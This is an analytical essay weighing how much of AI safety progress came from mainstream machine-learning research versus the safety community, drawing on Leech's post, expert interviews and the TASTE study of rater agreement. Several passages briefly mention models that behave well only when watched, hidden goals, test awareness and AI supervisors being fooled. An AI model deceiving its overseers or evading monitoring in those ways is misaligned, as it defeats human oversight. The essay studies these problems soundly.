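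Shimi asked for counterexamples, and the founding papers of the three programs provide some. Adversarial training made image classifiers harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, so mainstream researchers gave up some capability for robustness. Conversely, Hendrycks and colleagues created MMLU partly out of concern about safety, and developers used it to advertise their models' capabilities. Shimi's generalization may hold on average, but a researcher's motive does not reliably indicate whether a particular result will advance safety or capabilities.

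Another reply is that any estimate of this kind has a problem, because some parts of safety can replace one another but others are all necessary. If a safe system needs both resistance to attack and the right goals, a thousand people working on the first can't make up for having nobody on the second. Removing either kind of work would then lose the whole benefit, so there is no clear answer to which group contributed 70 percent of it.

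Leech also corrected a claim about MIRI. He had cited its 2016 plan to spend half its time on machine learning as a sign that even MIRI valued research on current systems. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that its researchers still looked at those problems periodically but mostly hadn't found them tractable enough to focus on heavily.

After reading the replies, Leech wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound." That is fair if the argument is only that mainstream work contributes something and that the field is enormous. That argument doesn't support the title's stronger claim, because the size of the contribution depends on the numbers. Leech said the model could be very useful if anyone replaced the count of people with a measure of their productivity on the real problem.

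His forecast that mainstream researchers would do more safety work over time has been more accurate. Safety's share of papers at leading machine-learning conferences has grown rapidly since 2019, mostly through papers with no known tie to the organized safety community. Transformer also reported that applications to the MATS training program rose roughly twentyfold over three years. A count of 110 safety researchers, and any ratio based on it, is therefore far out of date.

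### Whether the work would have happened anyway

Even a perfect count of useful work wouldn't measure leverage, which depends on how soon somebody else would have done the same thing.

A commenter on Leech's post argued that companies would have paid for safety research even without any concern about AGI. The commenter was installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics, where their team had to build additional models to catch unusual images and check that each picture showed the right part of the body. The commenter said that every major company using machine learning had similar trouble, and that European privacy law and scandals over racist output added to the pressure. Much of the work at Anthropic and Redwood Research therefore seemed "very un-neglected" to the commenter.

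The same commenter gave a good reason not to rely on these incentives. Companies and regulators wanted AI systems that could explain their decisions, and researchers had responded with dozens of methods. But the commenter thought that more than 90 percent of explainability research did little to show how models work. Most of it was meant to increase people's trust, often without measuring whether trust rose or whether the system deserved it. Very little of it produced the kind of explanation an auditor would need. The commenter knew of only one project that explained models at the level of neurons and weights, the circuits work by Olah and colleagues.

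Companies also have less reason to fix faults that customers can't see. A chatbot that insults people loses business at once, but one that behaves well only when someone might be watching still looks like a good product. Commercial pressure therefore explains research on reliability and misuse much better than it explains research on hidden goals.

Independent discovery is another sign that an idea would have arrived anyway. The two 2013 papers on adversarial examples appeared within months of each other, so losing one of the groups would probably have delayed the subject only slightly. But because both groups were mainstream, this overlap lowers the counterfactual contribution of each group without lowering that of mainstream research as a whole. Without mainstream research, neither paper would have appeared. Safety researchers can also replace one another, as when two safety teams found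 at about the same time that sparse autoencoders did no better than simple probes.

Cases where two groups had the same idea are also easier to find than cases where an idea was missed because the one person likely to discover it chose another career, since historians can't list ideas that nobody had.

If a discovery would have been made anyway, the benefit of making it earlier depends on when people need it. Suppose safety researchers produce a good test for hidden goals in 2027, and that without them it would have appeared in 2030. If the first model dangerous enough to need the test arrives in 2028, their work provides two years of protection. If that model arrives in 2033, the test would have been ready anyway, and having it three years earlier matters only for what other researchers built on it in the meantime.

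AI systems that do research complicate this calculation. In the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents took only hours to find better ways to reduce well-measured faults than human researchers had proposed. If agents can later do much of safety research that fast, doing it a year early probably gains less than it would have in 2020. Early work on what to measure should keep more of its value, since the agents depended on existing benchmarks.

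The case that safety groups made a difference is strongest where they applied an existing method to a new question. Anthropic, for example, used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Two people interviewed in *Big Picture AI Safety* described AI-risk thinking's contribution this way. Jamie Bernardi said that stories about AI takeover had led to a kind of testing that safety standards wouldn't otherwise have included. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organization FAR.AI, valued the community for noticing problems before there was obvious evidence of them.

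Academics would also have struggled to do some of this work, whatever their motives. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Gleave told the magazine that academic computer science "is not structured to support that." Research on existing models costs far less, but experiments on the internals of the largest commercial models still need the owners' permission. Leech's 90,000 academics were therefore much better placed to invent methods than to apply them to the models that safety researchers now most want to study.

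### The dispute under Matthews's post

People argued about the same question again in April 2026. The journalist Dylan Matthews, who met Olah at the 2015 conference, had written that year that effective altruists were wasting their effort on AI. He took this back in *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026). He wrote that the people he had doubted had since done very influential work, and he credited Olah with more or less founding mechanistic interpretability.

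A skeptical reader replied that there was no clear evidence that the AI safety community had changed the course of AI for the better. The reader argued that companies would have worked on interpretability anyway because customers don't want a black box, and would have built checks on misbehaving models because reliable products need them. Even the public's fear of intelligent machines, the reader added, could have come from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

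Some readers who replied answered a different question. One pointed out that interpretability tools could now identify misaligned models, which shows that the research works but not that it needed the safety community. Another listed government safety institutes, METR and MATS as achievements. A third objected that the skeptic had already questioned the benefit of such steps toward safety.

A rough count, by company, of citations to the previous year's interpretability papers was more relevant. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were ahead of OpenAI, which was well ahead of everyone else. If customers' dislike of black boxes had driven the research, companies selling similar products to similar customers should have done similar amounts of it. The difference suggests that the beliefs of founders and staff mattered. But this is only one comparison, and the person who made it expected disagreement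 about which papers to include. A company might also lead because it hired the best-known researchers, who would otherwise have continued the work elsewhere.

The argument that commercial incentives were enough is unconvincing for interpretability, at least at its present scale. It is stronger for robustness, because spam filters and malware detectors had paying users and determined attackers long before AI safety groups existed.

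One participant suggested that the safety community may have made the race to build powerful AI start earlier and go faster by helping to found and promote the leading AI companies, a more serious criticism than the skeptic's. henryaj raised a similar possibility in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, in response to Matthews. Five of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that people would suspect something had gone wrong if climate activists had founded the three biggest oil companies. Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because releasing ChatGPT widely gave the public and governments experience with AI.

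None of the estimates under Leech's post includes this effect. Shlegeris's figure of 70 percent is a share of the useful research, so it could be right even if the safety community had made the world more dangerous in other ways.

### Research that contributed little

Adversarial robustness, mechanistic interpretability and evaluation are poor evidence about mainstream research in general, because they are among the areas that became important to AI safety. An estimate based only on them would overstate how much mainstream research typically contributed. A fair estimate must also count the research that contributed little or nothing to safety.

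The explainability methods that the radiology commenter criticized are one candidate. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets a specification, may be another. Shimi argued that they weren't yet much use for AI safety because nobody could write the specifications. No one knows how to define "recognizes kittens" precisely enough for a proof, let alone "doesn't manipulate us". Soares and Fallenstein had left such work to the researchers already doing it. If Shimi was right, those researchers were improving the proofs while the main obstacle was the lack of specifications.

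*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a follow-up to Critch and Krueger's report, scored existing research areas for helpfulness. It gave research on inputs unlike the training data 1 out of 10, compared with 3 for agent foundations, the theoretical work that made up most of MIRI's 2014 agenda. The scores are one person's opinion, but they suggest how uneven mainstream contributions might be. The low-scoring area is close to "noise and outliers", the largest category in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. It also includes the problem the radiology team needed to solve, so research can be valuable to hospitals and still do little to prevent a catastrophe.

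Counting the failures affects estimates of the average researcher's contribution more than estimates of the total. In the worked example with Leech's model, academics contribute about twice as much as the safety groups in total. But 90,000 academics produce the equivalent of only 234 safety researchers, so the average academic contributes about 1/385 as much as someone in a safety group. Mainstream research could have supplied most of the useful ideas and still be a poor place to look for the next one. The total is more useful to historians than to funders, who need to know what each additional researcher is likely to add.

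The choice of programs also leaves out areas where safety groups had more influence on the methods. Leech credited these groups with debate, a proposal for supervising AI that people can't easily check, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A history built around such areas would credit safety groups with more of the methods, but it would also need to count the groups' failures. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, thought that past projects based only on theory "did not work that well" and expected the same of current ones.

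It can even be hard to tell whether a contribution helped or hurt safety research. Leech's list of useful academic ideas included AIXI, a mathematical description from 2000 of an ideal learning agent. Two of the experts thought MIRI had relied too heavily on idealized models like AIXI. If they were right, AIXI helped lead safety researchers in the wrong direction.

A better test would use research projects chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. One possible sample is the grants that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, made for AI safety research in 2015. Many went to academics outside the safety community. Researchers could follow every project for ten years, including those that led nowhere, and record which ones later safety work used. Even this sample would favor relevant work, because applicants had to describe their projects as safety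 research. A random sample of machine-learning papers from the same year would show how often useful ideas came from people who never applied.

### Interviews with safety experts

Expert opinion might provide the measure of productivity that Leech lacked. *Big Picture AI Safety*, one of the more detailed records of such opinion, reports interviews from March 2023 to February 2024. When asked which research would most reduce existential risk, six of the 17 experts chose mechanistic interpretability, though two were negative about it. Four chose *black-box evaluation*, which tests a model's behavior without examining its internals, and four wanted more research to help governments regulate AI. Gleave argued for robustness, partly because many plans rely on one AI system to supervise another, and the supervisor must be hard to fool.

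The experts were judging which research looked promising, not which past work had mattered. Their answers also differ from what Anthropic relied on two years later in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which used interpretability only to check other evidence. The experts weren't necessarily wrong, since they were thinking about future systems. Evan Hubinger, for example, believed that only interpretability could rule out deception. But Ajeya Cotra's opinion has held up best so far. She thought that black-box evaluation might provide up to 85 percent of what was needed and that nobody had yet made much progress on interpretability, and she wanted more effort to go into evaluation.

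When discussing past mistakes, nine of the experts criticized the field's reliance on certain theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight thought the field was too insular, and two of these wanted more contact with universities, where safety researchers could find reviewers and talented colleagues. Hubinger defended the early theorists by saying that they had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. That explains why they couldn't test their ideas about superintelligence, but not why they left the study of real neural networks to others, since the image classifiers of 2013 were good enough for Szegedy and colleagues to discover adversarial examples.

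The sample limits what these numbers can show. The interviewer chose people partly for their seniority and variety of opinion, and partly because they were easy to reach. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticism. Nine people criticized a reliance on theory, but the other eight may not have approved of it, because the interviews didn't cover every topic with every person.

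### How often experts agree

A larger survey would help only if experts can recognize valuable safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something close to this by measuring how well people agreed when judging research proposals, as a first step toward finding out whether AI models could judge them.

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments, three for each of 45 research questions.
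2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each set of three.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and said how confident they were.
4. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two who had rated the same proposals in the other pair.

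Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49 percent afterward. Agreement was 68 percent when researchers had discussed a set and said they were strongly confident, but those cases were less than a fifth of the comparisons.

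Baig and colleagues then kept only confident preferences where the scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, some from the same research question and some from different ones. They estimated that other researchers would match the preferred answer 77 percent of the time. A stricter method, which used only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83 percent but covered only 50 pairs. The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the answers 60 percent of the time.

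The 77 percent therefore describes the cases that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear, and people's agreement on an ordinary pair was much lower. Agreement is also different from being right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each pick it with probability *q*, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

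If they agree 68 percent of the time, *q* is 0.8, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they agree 53 percent of the time, *q* is about 0.62. But researchers who share training and opinions probably make some of the same mistakes, so they could agree 68 percent of the time and be right less than 80 percent of the time.

The researchers also had little time. Raters spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing each group of 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal, as a commenter on LessWrong's post about *TASTE* calculated. Some disagreements arose because someone had misread the text. More experienced people with more time might agree more often.

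Judging past research should be easier in one respect, because its results are known. A rater in 2026 can see that developers use probes to detect misuse and that sparse autoencoders have often disappointed. But the rater must also imagine what would have happened without the work, which is harder. Estimating a figure like Shlegeris's 70 percent requires both kinds of judgment about thousands of people. He had far more relevant experience than some of the raters in *TASTE*, but his figure is one person's estimate, and nobody measured how closely other people's independent estimates would have matched it.

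Baig and colleagues' procedure could provide that measurement. Several experts, including some from outside the safety community, could separately score a list of past contributions without seeing who had made them, then discuss their differences and score the contributions again. If they still disagreed as often as the raters in *TASTE* did at first, a single percentage for the mainstream's share of progress would depend mostly on which experts were chosen.
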